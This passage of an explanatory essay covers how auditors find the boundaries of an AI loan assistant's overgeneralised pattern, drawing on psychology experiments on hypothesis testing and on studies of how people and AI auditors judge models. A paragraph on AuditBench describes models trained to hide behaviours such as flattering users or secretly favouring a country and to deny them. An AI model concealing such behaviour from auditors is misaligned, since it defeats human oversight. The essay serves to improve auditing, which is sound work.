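| Reject the data | Put the letter down to a technical fault or to chance |
| Profess uncertainty | Say that it is unclear whether the letter is genuine |
| Exclude the data from the theory | Decide that the pattern was only ever about small businesses |
| Hold the data in abeyance | File the letter as a puzzle to solve later |
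| Reinterpret the data | Read the friendly wording as a polite way to discourage |
| Make a peripheral change | Keep the pattern but add "except this applicant" |
| Change the theory | Conclude that low income matters too |

Only the last response gives the auditor a properly narrower schema. Several of the others are reasonable after a single letter, because a language model can give different answers to the same application and some letters are flukes. But the auditor can also use this as an excuse to dismiss letters that contradict the schema. In one experiment that Chinn and Brewer describe, people trying to discover a rule knew that 20% of their results might be wrong. They often assumed that the results that contradicted their hypothesis were among the wrong ones.

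Chinn and Brewer (1993), in *Factors that Influence How People Respond to Anomalous Data*, measured how strong this resistance can be. They had 64 undergraduates read about the theory that a meteor caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous period, along with seven pieces of evidence for it. Half also read about a rival theory that volcanoes caused the extinction. All the students then read a finding that contradicted the meteor theory, for example that a layer of clay had built up over 10,000 years rather than within a few months or years.

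Of the 32 students who strongly believed the meteor theory, only four accepted that the finding was both valid and inconsistent with it. Six of the ten who had come to prefer the volcano theory accepted this. Some students read that many scientists around the world had reached the same result by two independent methods, but on average they found it no more believable than did students who read about a single, vaguely described study. Of the 16 who rejected the stronger evidence, seven attacked one of the methods and ignored the other.

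I would not call all of these students stubborn, since they had just read seven pieces of evidence for the theory. Those who accepted the contradictory finding also lowered their belief in the theory.

Chinn and Brewer expected a plausible alternative to help students give up a theory, based on an earlier study of students who thought an object's weight determines how much water it displaces. Many gave up this idea after experimenting, and the rest did so once somebody told them the right principle. In the meteor experiment, however, reading about volcanoes did not measurably change how much students' belief in the meteor theory fell. Chinn and Brewer suggest this was because most undergraduates feel no pressing need for a theory of Cretaceous extinctions. An auditor who has to deliver a report presumably needs a theory of the assistant, and may keep a poor one until a better one is available.

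### A rule with exceptions

Making a peripheral change is the response most likely to look like progress, because the auditor has accepted the letter and written it down. Nosofsky, Palmeri and McKinley (1994), in *Rule-Plus-Exception Model of Classification Learning*, proposed that people often learn categories in just this way, by forming simple rules and remembering occasional exceptions. Their model is called RULEX, and Palmeri and Nosofsky (1993), in *Generalizations by Rule Models and Exemplar Models of Category Learning*, describe its steps:

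1. Look for one feature that sorts every example correctly.
2. If there is none, look for one feature that sorts most of them correctly.
3. If no single feature does well enough, try combinations of features.
4. Once a rule is in place, store examples that contradict it as exceptions, and check these before applying the rule.

Pattern (a) combines two features, self-employment and low income, so a learner of this kind might never learn it. Suppose the auditor reads 20 letters. Twelve are discouraging letters to self-employed people on low incomes, two are encouraging letters to self-employed people on high incomes, and six are encouraging letters to salaried people, some of them on low incomes. The rule "self-employed people get discouraging letters" is right for 18 of the 20, or 90%. In the version of RULEX that best fitted Palmeri and Nosofsky's participants, a rule's accuracy had to exceed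 a threshold somewhere between 60% and 80%. The learner would therefore keep the rule and treat the letters to the two high earners as exceptions.

The result then depends heavily on what the auditor remembers about the exceptions. RULEX often stores only some of an exception's features. If the auditor remembered "self-employed people on high incomes", the exception would also cover future cases, and together with the rule it would amount to pattern (a). Remembering only "that surgeon in March" would leave the rule as broad as before.

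Palmeri and Nosofsky tested the model, RULEX, on 227 students, who learned to sort drawings of rockets by their planet of origin. Two of the three most common ways of sorting new rockets fitted a rule about a single feature. The third fitted people who compared each new rocket with ones they remembered, and RULEX greatly underestimated how common it was. So some people may have no rule to revise, and for them a contrasting case is one more example. No simple rule worked for all the rockets, so it made sense to use a rule with exceptions. The experiment shows how people can use such a rule, but not that they would keep it if a better one were available.

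### A good contrasting letter and a bad one

The evidence suggests that a contrasting case is most likely to narrow an auditor's schema under three conditions:

1. It aligns easily with cases the auditor already knows.
2. It differs from them in one relevant feature, apart from whatever follows from that feature.
3. The auditor cannot easily set it aside as an error or an exception.

The florist with the market stall, whom the assistant advised to wait, offers a good contrast. The auditor resubmits her application with takings that are five times as high but still seasonal. Suppose the assistant replies that even her quietest months would cover the repayments, and encourages her to apply now. The auditor can match the two letters almost line by line, and the level of her takings stands out as the reason for the different advice. She is still self-employed and has a business, so the new letter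 contradicts both (b) and (c).

This letter meets the first two conditions but not yet the third. It could still be a fluke, which the auditor should check by submitting both versions of the application several times. It might also be an exception for florists, or the assistant might be reacting to how unusual it is for a market stall to earn so much. To check this, the auditor can make the same change to applications from the translator and from, say, a roofer. The two applications in each pair should be as alike as possible, but the pairs should be quite different from one another. If all three high earners get encouraging letters, the obvious thing these "exceptions" share is a high income, and changing the rule becomes simpler than keeping a list of exceptions.

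An encouraging letter to a self-employed surgeon would be a bad contrast. Suppose she earns a great deal, has banked with the lender for twenty years, has large savings and wants a small loan for a car. Her letter contradicts (b) just as much as the florist's does. But the assistant mentions her savings and her long history with the lender, and nothing in the florist's original letter corresponds to either. The auditor may decide that the assistant makes an exception for doctors, or for old customers, and can't tell from her letter whether either explanation is true.

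## Choosing among patterns that fit the same examples

Until an auditor thinks to ask for a contrasting letter, they have only the letters already in hand. The first four discouraging letters all went to self-employed people on low incomes, and they fitted three patterns: (a) self-employed people on low incomes, (b) all self-employed people, and (c) anyone who mentions a business. Whether the letters favour (a) depends on how the auditor found them, and the auditor can calculate how strongly they do.

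### The number game

In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, the psychologist Tenenbaum studied this kind of choice with a game about the numbers from 1 to 100. A computer program accepts only the numbers that fit a simple concept, such as "odd" or "between 30 and 45". Players see one or more numbers picked at random from those the program accepts, then judge how likely it is to accept others.

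When the eight players saw only the number 16, they gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, though they thought 8 a little more likely than 9, and 17 more likely than 87. When the examples were 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated powers of two as nearly certain and everything else as nearly impossible, even though all four examples are also even numbers. After seeing 60, 80, 10 and 30, they settled on multiples of ten, although all four are also multiples of five. When the examples were 16, 23, 19 and 20, which fit no simple rule, they accepted numbers in the same range and up to two or three beyond it.

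Tenenbaum explains these judgments with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. Each pattern has a prior, which is how probable the player takes it to be before seeing the examples. After n random examples that all fit the pattern, its probability is proportional to

prior × (1 / size)ⁿ

where the size is the number of cases the pattern covers. A program that accepts only the ten multiples of ten will show any particular one of them with probability 1/10. A program that accepts all 20 multiples of five will show that same number with probability 1/20. Four examples that are all multiples of ten are therefore 2⁴, or 16, times as likely to come from the first program. Tenenbaum calls this preference for smaller patterns the size principle, and it gets stronger with every example. There are 50 even numbers in the game and only six powers of two (leaving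 out 1), so a single example favours "powers of two" by about 8 to 1, and four examples favour it by about 4,800 to 1.

The priors limit this preference for smaller patterns. "Powers of two except 4 and 32" covers only four numbers, so by size alone it explains 16, 8, 2 and 64 about five times as well as "powers of two" does. But it has a low prior because it's such an odd rule that hardly anyone would consider it.

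The player judges a new number by adding up the probabilities of all the patterns that include it. After one example many patterns are still plausible, which is why the players' first ratings were cautious. Tenenbaum's full model, with 5,083 possible patterns, accounted for 91% of the variation in the ratings. A version without the size principle accounted for 74%, and a version that used only the smallest pattern that fit the examples accounted for 47%. The study had only eight players, and Tenenbaum could adjust two of the model's settings, but he found much the same when people learned invented words from photographs. They were unsure how far a word extended after one example, but after three Dalmatians they took it to mean Dalmatians rather than dogs in general.

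### Four letters collected in two ways

Suppose the lender has 100 test applications. Ten come from people in group (a), 20 from people in group (b) and 40 from people in group (c), with each group containing the one before it. The auditor initially thinks the three patterns equally likely. The auditor then draws letters at random from all the discouraging ones the assistant wrote, and each turns out to be addressed to somebody in group (a). The probabilities change as follows:

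| Letters drawn | (a) Self-employed, low income | (b) All self-employed | (c) Anyone who mentions a business |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| 2 | 76% | 19% | 5% |
| 4 | 94% | 6% | 0.4% |

After four letters the patterns stand at 256:16:1. If (b) were the real pattern, half of the discouraging letters would have gone to self-employed people on high incomes, and the chance of drawing none of those in four attempts is 1 in 16. If (c) were the real pattern, three quarters would have gone to people outside group (a), and the chance of missing them all is 1 in 256. What counts against the wider patterns is that the auditor had a good chance of seeing other kinds of letter and didn't. (The calculation lets the auditor draw the same letter twice, but forbidding this makes little difference.)

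Suppose the auditor had no access to the full set of letters. The auditor instead picked four applications from self-employed people on low incomes, submitted them, and got four discouraging letters back. This result was certain under all three patterns, so the probability of each stays at one third. Another 400 letters of this kind would not change these probabilities.

The first procedure is strong sampling, in which the examples come from the pattern itself. The second is weak sampling, in which someone chooses cases without regard to the pattern and then checks whether they fit it. Under weak sampling, a case that fits can rule out patterns that exclude it, but it does not favour a small pattern over a large one.

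The assistant should encourage a self-employed applicant with a high income. After four randomly drawn letters, the auditor should put the chance of a discouraging reply to such an applicant at about 6%, the combined probability of (b) and (c). After four hand-picked applications, the chance is still 67%. An auditor who picked the applications by hand but reasons as if the letters were random will be 94% sure that the assistant is doing what the lender intended, when the evidence supports only 33%.

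Even with random letters, the conclusion depends on the auditor's priors. An auditor who initially thought (b) was 16 times as likely as (a) would consider them equally likely after the four draws. A pattern that never occurred to the auditor, such as a reaction to the word "invoice", in effect has a prior of zero, which no number of letters can raise.

### Whether people allow for how examples were chosen

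In *Selective sampling and inductive inference*, Hayes, Banner and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment that closely matches the auditor's two ways of collecting letters. University students learned about 20 small birds on an unexplored island, all of which had "plaxium blood". Some students heard that scientists had sampled only small birds because they were short of time. Others heard that the scientists had sampled only animals that tested positive for plaxium. The students then judged whether other animals, from a sparrow to a lizard, would have plaxium blood.

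The students who had heard about the screening test extended the property less widely. This is sensible, because if owls and lizards had plaxium blood, some of them would probably have passed the test and appeared in the sample. When the scientists had looked only at small birds, owls would have been absent whether or not they had plaxium blood. Hayes and colleagues found the same difference in all four of their main experiments. The difference depended partly on whether students also saw animals without plaxium, such as a crow and a frog. Their model predicts that such examples matter most to people who know that only small birds were sampled, since they have no other reason to rule out other animals.

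So people can take into account how someone chose the examples, at least when they are told plainly, but they don't always do so. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people followed the size principle more often when the instructions made strong sampling explicit, but not consistently. Navarro, Dry and Lee, in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, found that most people's judgments fitted a mixture of strong and weak sampling, and that the mixture varied widely from person to person.

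A mixture can be reasonable. Navarro and colleagues imagine someone learning how strong beer is from four Australian beers, all with about 4.6% alcohol. Two are the same brand, and similar places serve all four, so the drinker should not be too surprised by a Belgian beer with 8.5%. A cautious learner may treat the four examples as if they were only two. If the auditor's four random letters all came from one branch of the lender, the auditor might also count them as two and be 76% confident in (a) instead of 94%.

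Auditors should therefore record how they found each letter. Forty discouraging letters could be strong evidence for a narrow pattern or no evidence at all, and a colleague who reads them later cannot tell which from the letters alone.

### Wason's 2-4-6 task

Unlike players of the number game, who have to work with the examples they are given, an auditor can usually choose what to test next. The best-known experiment on how people make this choice is reported in the psychologist Peter Wason's *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960). Wason told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a simple rule. To discover it, they wrote down other sets of three numbers, with their reasons for choosing them, and Wason told them whether each set followed the rule. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident.

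The rule was "three numbers in increasing order of magnitude". Most students first thought of something narrower, such as numbers going up in twos, and then tried sets like 8, 10, 12, which always fit the actual rule too. Only six students got the rule right on their first announcement, while 22 announced a wrong rule and one never announced any.

The six successful students tried eight sets on average before announcing a rule, while the 22 who were wrong tried fewer than four. For every set that fitted their current idea, the successful students also tried an average of 1.79 that did not, compared with 0.24 for the others. Even after Wason told students that their rule was wrong, the next set they tried still fitted that rule more than half the time. Three students kept announcing the same rule in different words.

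The students' first guess was reasonable. By the size principle, 2, 4, 6 is much better evidence for "going up in twos" than for "increasing", because very few of the possible increasing sets go up in twos. But Wason chose the example to suggest a rule that was too narrow, rather than drawing it at random, and the students had to find this out through their own tests.

### What a positive test can and cannot refute

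Psychologists often called the students' behaviour "confirmation bias", a tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, thought this label confused making positive tests with avoiding contrary evidence. A positive test uses a case that one's hypothesis predicts will show the pattern, such as 8, 10, 12 for someone who believes in "going up in twos". A negative test uses a case that the hypothesis predicts will not show it, such as 2, 4, 7. Someone who makes a positive test can still find out that their hypothesis is wrong.

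Whether it can do so depends on how the cases covered by the hypothesis relate to those covered by the real pattern. Klayman and Ha distinguish five possible relations, which apply to the loan assistant like this:

| Auditor's hypothesis about who is discouraged | Real pattern | Relation | Tests that can refute the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed people on low incomes | All self-employed people | Hypothesis lies wholly inside the real pattern | Negative only |
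| All self-employed people | Self-employed people on low incomes | Hypothesis surrounds the real pattern | Positive only |
| All self-employed people | Everyone on a low income | The two partly overlap | Positive or negative |
| All self-employed people | All salaried people | The two have no cases in common | Positive or negative |
| All self-employed people | All self-employed people | The two are identical | None |

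The first row describes both Wason's task and the overgeneralised assistant. If every case covered by the hypothesis also belongs to the real pattern, every positive test must come out as the hypothesis predicts. The auditor can spend a year submitting applications from self-employed people on low incomes, get only discouraging letters, and never learn that the assistant also discourages the high earners. The same procedure left all three patterns at one third in the calculation above, yet the run of correct predictions may make the auditor more and more confident.

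Auditors are especially likely to start with a hypothesis that is too narrow, because the obvious one to test first is the pattern the developer intended. If the assistant has overgeneralised, the pattern it learned covers the intended cases and others too. Testing only the intended cases can show that the assistant does what it should in them, but not whether it does the same thing in other cases.

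For auditors who already suspect that the assistant discourages all self-employed people, an application from a self-employed person with a high income is a positive test, and an encouraging letter would refute their suspicion. The same application is a negative test for a colleague who believes (a). Auditors can therefore keep the habit of positive testing and still find the boundary, as long as they take a wider pattern seriously enough to test it.

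Klayman and Ha describe a version of Wason's task by Tweney and colleagues (1980) that worked this way. The experimenter called each set of numbers "DAX" or "MED" instead of saying whether it conformed to the rule. DAX sets were in increasing order and all others were MED. People did much better than usual, even though they made fewer negative tests. They treated DAX and MED as two rules to discover and ran positive tests of both. The lender could also ask its auditors to describe two patterns, one for the applicants the assistant discourages and one for those it encourages. An auditor who guesses that it encourages everyone on a high income would then have a reason to try a self-employed applicant with a high income.

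### When positive testing is sensible

Klayman and Ha mainly defend positive testing, arguing that it is often the best way to prove oneself wrong if the pattern is rare and the hypothesis covers roughly the right number of cases.

Suppose the assistant discourages only the 20 self-employed people among 100 applicants, but the auditor thinks it discourages the 20 people on low incomes. Ten people are in both groups. If the auditor picks someone on a low income at random, there is a 50% chance that the person is salaried and gets an encouraging letter, which refutes the hypothesis. If the auditor picks one of the 80 people on higher incomes, the chance of finding someone the assistant discourages is 10 in 80, or 12.5%. The positive test, picking someone on a low income, is therefore four times as likely to expose the error.

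When the hypothesis and the real pattern are the same size, this advantage is (1 − p)/p, where p is the share of all cases that show the pattern. It is 4 when p is 20%, as in the example, and 99 when p is 1%. It disappears when p is 50%. Klayman and Ha point out that people mostly investigate rare things, such as schizophrenia or stars with planets, so the habit serves them well in daily life. Counterexamples can be very hard to find among all the cases that a hypothesis excludes.

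The choice of test also depends on which errors are worse. In Klayman and Ha's example, a personnel director who worries more about hiring an incompetent person than about turning away a good one should examine people judged competent, which is a positive test. With a serious infectious disease, missing a real case is worse than treating a healthy person, so it makes sense to examine people who tested negative.

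An auditor looking for overgeneralisation is closer to the doctor than to the director. The people at risk are those the assistant discourages even though the auditor's hypothesis predicts it won't. The hypothesis isn't roughly the right size either, since the intended pattern, (a), covers ten applicants and pattern (b) covers twenty. So the usual argument for positive testing doesn't apply here.

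Even so, choosing negative tests at random is not a good alternative. If the real pattern is (b), only ten of the 90 applicants outside group (a) will wrongly get discouraging letters, so a randomly chosen one has an 11% chance of exposing the problem. Klayman and Ha also consider starting from cases known to show the pattern and checking whether they fit the hypothesis. The auditor could draw one of the assistant's discouraging letters and look up the applicant. Half of these letters went to high earners, so one draw has a 50% chance of refuting (a), and four draws have a 94% chance. This is strong sampling again, because the examples are drawn from the pattern itself. The test requires a complete record of the letters, though, and a record of real customers can't expose the problem if no self-employed person on a high income ever applied.

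### The two letters that separate the patterns

An auditor who can write applications can choose ones that separate (a), (b) and (c) instead of relying on luck. Two of the earlier applications are enough. The assistant encourages the self-employed person on a high income only under (a), and it discourages the salaried person with the sister's bakery only under (c).

If the three patterns are equally likely, the auditor can send either application first. Each has a one-in-three chance of settling the question alone, and otherwise the auditor needs the other as well. After four random letters to group (a), the order matters because the self-employed high earner's application will settle the question 94% of the time. The application about the bakery will almost always bring an encouraging reply, leaving the auditor to choose between (a) and (b).

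These two letters help the auditor choose because the patterns give different results for them. If the auditor also wants to consider "everyone on a low income", a letter from a salaried person on a low income who mentions no business will separate that pattern from the other three. For each pattern added, the auditor needs at least one case where its result differs from those of the patterns not yet ruled out.

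Any single reply may still be a fluke. Klayman and Ha extend their analysis to results with some unavoidable error, and most of their advice still holds. The auditor should still prefer the test most likely to contradict the hypothesis, after subtracting the contradictions expected even if the hypothesis were as good as possible. If the assistant discourages one high earner in twenty by chance, one discouraging letter in twenty is no reason to give up (a).

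### Human and AI auditors

People who check the work of AI systems often start out believing that it is good. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied people who judged a language model's answers, knowing that it was usually but not always right. In one study, participants could check the answers through online research, and afterwards they were more confident in them, including the wrong ones. In another, some of the 192 participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers to a question. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but it gave no overall advantage.

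These participants were judging single answers, not looking for a pattern, so the results apply only loosely to auditors. But they suggest that research can strengthen a mistaken first impression, much as a run of positive tests can, and that seeing a case for the alternative helps most when the first impression is wrong.

Developers increasingly use AI systems as auditors, so it matters whether these systems share this habit. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, tested this with a version of the 2-4-6 task. They ran eight language models, three of them both with and without a "thinking" mode, in which the model writes out reasoning before it answers, making eleven versions in total. In each of 80 games, the model saw three numbers that fitted four different rules and had 45 turns to find the one the experimenters had picked. On each turn, it stated a guess, proposed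 a new set of numbers and learned whether the set fitted the hidden rule.

All eleven models mostly proposed sets that fitted their own guess. The models' success rates ranged from 6% to 73%, and those that tried more sets contradicting their guess tended to succeed more often. This does not explain why thinking helped, since Qwen3-32B, for instance, found 41% of the rules with thinking and 33% without, but proposed far fewer contradicting sets with thinking.

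Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two instructions that had helped people. One told the model to take a property of its last set and construct a set that was the opposite in that respect. The other was the DAX and MED version of the task. For the six models in thinking mode, the average success rate rose from 42% to 56%. Across all eleven models, it rose from about 32% to 39%. Without thinking mode there was no clear gain, since the first instruction raised success slightly and the second lowered it. Training could partly replace the instruction. After the researchers trained models on their own earlier games played under the "opposites" instruction, the models found more rules even when the instruction was absent. They also got better at a different puzzle, working out which objects switch on a machine, though not by as much as when they were given the instruction for that puzzle directly.

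The hidden rules in these games were not always wider than the model's guess, so a positive test was sometimes the right choice. Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) criticise earlier studies on this ground in *FALSIFYBENCH* and present a game in which the first guess is nearly always too narrow. The player sees three examples, such as a pocketed bat, a skimmer (a seabird) and a tarsius glis (a small primate), and has to find the category they belong to. The answer is "animals", but all three examples are vertebrates, so the player has to try something like a beetle to discover that the category is wider.

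This game closely resembles auditing an overgeneralised assistant from letters to the people it was supposed to discourage. The best of the 12 models, GPT-5.2-Chat, solved 75% of the 100 games, and 27% of its tests were positive. For most of the models that did not reason at length before answering, 66% to 82% of tests were positive, and the best of them solved 41% of the games. Across the 12 models, more positive testing went with less success (correlation −0.78). Bertolazzi and colleagues also found this link across individual games after allowing for differences between models. Neither finding proves that negative testing caused the success, since a model that understands the task better may both choose better tests and draw better conclusions from them. The newest models are considerably more capable than those in either study, so these success rates probably understate what an AI auditor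 can do now.

The easiest step for a lender that uses an AI auditor is to tell it to look for counterexamples, at least if the auditor is a model that reasons before answering. The "opposites" instruction suits the loan letters well. The auditor would start from an application by a self-employed person on a low income and change the low income to a high one, which gives the contrasting case that decides between (a) and the wider patterns.

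A general instruction to make negative tests would be riskier. Suppose the real pattern is (a) but the AI auditor believes it is (c). Its negative tests would be applications from salaried people who mention no business. The assistant would encourage all of them, so the auditor would still believe that the assistant discourages everyone who mentions a business. It would be better for the auditor to write down several rival patterns, including at least one wider and one narrower than its favourite, and then choose applications for which these patterns imply different responses.

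This still depends on the auditor thinking of the right rival patterns, and AI auditors often fail before they get that far. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and not to admit to them. An AI auditor that could only converse with the models discovered the hidden behaviour in about 36% of its attempts. The three most helpful tools, which each had another model write a varied set of prompts, raised the success rate to between 52% and 58%. However, the gains were much smaller for models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations, and largely disappeared when those models had also been given the stronger training against confessing.

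Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools turned up relevant evidence without helping the auditor. The auditor might use the tool too little, fail to tell the evidence from noise, or see the evidence and not form a hypothesis from it. Telling an auditor to look for counterexamples is little help if it does not yet have a hypothesis near the truth. The scoring was also lenient about boundaries, because the auditor could make ten predictions and succeed if any one was right. An auditor of the loan assistant could list (a), (b) and (c) among its ten predictions and pass without having written to a self-employed person on a high income.

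## What people assume about an AI system from a few of its answers

When the assistant's letters fit patterns (a), (b) and (c) equally well, any preference for one comes from the auditor's prior beliefs. The argument's third premise is that an auditor learns as people do in psychology experiments. But psychologists often use invented material, such as "plaxium blood", so that participants have no existing opinions about it. Auditors have known people all their lives and have probably used chatbots for years, so they already have opinions about what the assistant is likely to do.

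### From one answer to the next

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise from one of a model's answers to another. They call this the "human generalization function", which maps what someone has seen a model get right or wrong to what they then expect of it elsewhere. In an online survey, participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey did not name any model, and its questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks. Each participant judged 15 pairs of questions, for a total of 18,972 judgments.

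Most randomly chosen pairs left people's estimates unchanged. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change someone's mind, and used more of those as the survey went on. They then tested BERT on 492 new pairs. Given one pair that had changed people's estimates and one that had not, BERT correctly told them apart about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the AI system's first answer was right. So people's generalisations are fairly predictable. Wrong answers also seem to change people's estimates more often than right ones, since BERT's predicted chance of a change averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

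These generalisations can make a better model worse to use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and a second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. The second model is at least as good on every question. But someone who sees it do well may give it all their mathematics, including single-variable calculus, and get a larger share of wrong answers than someone who uses the first model only for arithmetic.

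Vafa and colleagues tested whether this happens with eight real models, from the small Alpaca to GPT-4. They scored how well each model's answers matched people's expectations, as predicted by BERT. GPT-4 scored highest (0.569) and Alpaca lowest (0.466) for users who would rely on a model whenever they thought it more likely to be right than wrong. But for users who would first need to be 99% sure it was right, Alpaca scored highest (0.392) and GPT-4 lowest (0.379).

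The first ranking may reflect only how often the models were right. A person who gave every question a 62% chance of a correct answer would score about 0.46 with a model that is right 35% of the time, and 0.57 with one that is right 80% of the time. The second ranking depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the questions a model got wrong, and very little on how many it got wrong. On this measure, people would have been a little over 60% confident that GPT-4 and Alpaca would correctly answer the questions each got wrong. The difference is only about one percentage point, so it's safer to conclude that GPT-4's mistakes were no easier to foresee than those of a much weaker model. One likely reason is that people see a capable model succeed more often and so become more confident about every question, including those it will get wrong.

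People also seem to expect an AI system's ability in one area to predict its ability in others. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) reports a January 2023 experiment in which 203 online workers answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, the workers estimated their own score and that of a teammate, who was either another person or an AI system. Two-thirds of the workers then saw the real scores. The AI systems were versions of UnifiedQA and GPT-3, chosen to be about as accurate as the human teammates on each topic.

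Kelly and colleagues analysed the estimates with item response theory, a method common in school testing that treats a score as the result of a person's ability minus the difficulty of the questions. A version with a separate ability for each topic fitted the workers' estimates better than a version with a single ability, so the workers noticed that their teammates had strengths and weaknesses. But even after seeing an AI teammate's scores, they expected its abilities to be much more closely correlated than a human's, although the real correlations were similar. After the first round with a weak AI teammate, workers lowered their estimates for all four topics, including mathematics and video games, where their estimates had already been too low on average.

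An auditor with the same expectation might read twenty sensible replies to complaints and assume that the assistant's loan letters are sensible too.

### Easy for people, easy for the AI

A person who can solve a hard problem can usually solve an easy one. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested whether people expect the same of AI, which they call "human projection". People who do this should draw the strongest conclusions from failures on easy tasks and successes on hard ones. Suppose a strong pupil gets an easy sum right 99% of the time and a weak pupil 90%. The weak pupil is then ten times as likely to get it wrong. If the strong pupil solves a hard problem 40% of the time and the weak one 10%, the weak pupil is only one and a half times as likely to fail, so a mistake on the easy sum is stronger evidence that a pupil is weak. This is a good way to judge pupils,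 but it works for an AI system only if the same tasks are hard for it as for people.

Dreyfuss and Raux tested the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 on 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for people recruited online, but it failed about a fifth of the problems whether people found them easy or hard. In December 2023, 911 participants each saw ten of these problems and estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving each one. Another 222 estimated the chance for a randomly chosen person. When the share of people who had failed a problem was 10 percentage points higher, participants' estimates were about 6.5 points lower for a person and 3.2 points lower for ChatGPT. The actual drop in ChatGPT's success rate was close to zero.

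The participants then saw how ChatGPT had done on one other problem and revised an earlier estimate. A success on a hard problem raised their estimates more than a success on an easy one, and a failure on an easy problem lowered them more than a failure on a hard one. Difficulty had a larger effect for successes. In Dreyfuss and Raux's regression, seeing ChatGPT solve a problem with a human failure rate 80 percentage points higher than another's raised the estimate by about 13 points more.

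People also judge an AI system by how human its mistakes look. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 parents and expectant parents some useless answers from a chatbot on a parenting website. If a parent asked which car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install it would be a more understandable mistake than advice on baby food. Participants who saw the stranger kind of mistake lost more confidence in the chatbot, and 39% of them chose to receive a link to it, compared with 49% of those who saw the more understandable kind. A strange mistake would be a sign of low ability in a person, but it wasn't in this chatbot, which was mostly accurate.

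Such judgments depend only partly on how hard the task is for humans. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) reports three experiments in which people rated an AI system for detecting people in front of trains. Ratings fell by about 30 points when the system missed someone who was barely visible, and by only about 12 points more when a human would have easily spotted the person.

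The loan auditor may leave out cases that look too easy to test. The application from a salaried employee who mentions her sister's bakery is the only one that separates (c) from the other two patterns, but an auditor may skip it because no loan officer would mistake her for a business owner. A careful auditor may instead test an application with three sources of income and a disputed tax bill, because a human loan officer might get it wrong.

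### Expecting the AI to choose as people do

Mathematics problems have right answers, but much of what an auditor examines is a matter of judgment, such as how much risk to accept. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, tested what people expect in such cases. In January 2025, 300 people in the United States made nine economic decisions with small sums at stake. They then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose, on average, when it made the same decisions for a human user. They earned a bonus for each prediction close to the average choice of GPT-4o. Five of the decisions show the pattern:

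| Decision | People's average choice | Average prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens to give a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens to bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens to bet, out of 200, on a 50% chance of getting back 2.5 times as many | 92 | 97 | 123 |
| Whether to cooperate in a game where each player gains by not cooperating | 57% | 51% | 10% |
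| A number from 0 to 100, where the closest to two-thirds of the average wins | 51 | 49 | 24 |

He and colleagues placed participants' average prediction on a scale from 0 (people's average choice) to 1 (GPT-4o's average choice). Across the nine decisions, it ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so participants greatly overestimated how closely the AI's choices match people's. When they used three other models of the time for comparison, most of the predictions were again closer to the human choice, though a few were closer to the AI's.

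Participants also expected the AI to choose as they did. Someone who gave the stranger ten tokens more than average expected the AI to give about 3.5 more. The same was true when the AI had 200 tokens to share. Participants had not made that decision themselves, so they were not simply repeating an earlier answer.

An auditor who would lend to a self-employed person with a high income may therefore assume that the assistant would encourage such an applicant, and never submit the application that could show otherwise. A colleague who distrusts all self-employed borrowers might expect the assistant to write a discouraging letter and think it reasonable.

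He and colleagues also show that improving an AI system can leave its users worse off. Suppose people who decide without studying a problem are typically off by 1 unit. The AI is off by 2.1 units, but people notice only half of its error, so they think it is off by 1.05 and decide for themselves. An update then cuts the AI's error to 1.9 units, which people take to be 0.95. Those too busy to study the problem now leave the decision to the AI, and their typical error rises from 1 unit to 1.9. Similarly, a lender who sees a modest improvement in the loan assistant could stop checking its letters too soon.

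### A schema borrowed from people

Most of these results probably occur because people reuse a schema they formed by dealing with other people, which in Piaget's terms is assimilation. *Position* (2024), a paper on claims about human-level AI, cites psychological research on why people do this. Knowledge of oneself and of other people comes to mind easily, so it is a natural starting point for guesses about something unfamiliar.

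Dreyfuss and Raux have some of the best evidence for this. They compared the estimates for the randomly chosen person made by the most optimistic tenth of participants with other participants' estimates for ChatGPT. The two sets were almost the same in overall level and in how steeply they fell as difficulty increased. People seem to have thought of ChatGPT much as they would think of a person who is good at mathematics. He et al. ran their experiment again in September 2025 with 300 new participants, who predicted other people's choices instead of an AI's. On average, the original participants had projected their own choices onto the AI 87% as strongly as the new participants projected theirs onto other people.

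But the schema people apply to AI seems to be an altered version of the one they apply to each other. In Kelly and colleagues' experiment, it resembled a schema for someone who is clever at everything. Workers expected more uniform abilities from an AI than from a human, and their estimates of its score depended less on how well they thought they had done themselves. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, showed 900 people identical records of past predictions and attributed them to an AI model, a human forecaster or a random device. A better record raised people's expectations most when they thought it was a human's.

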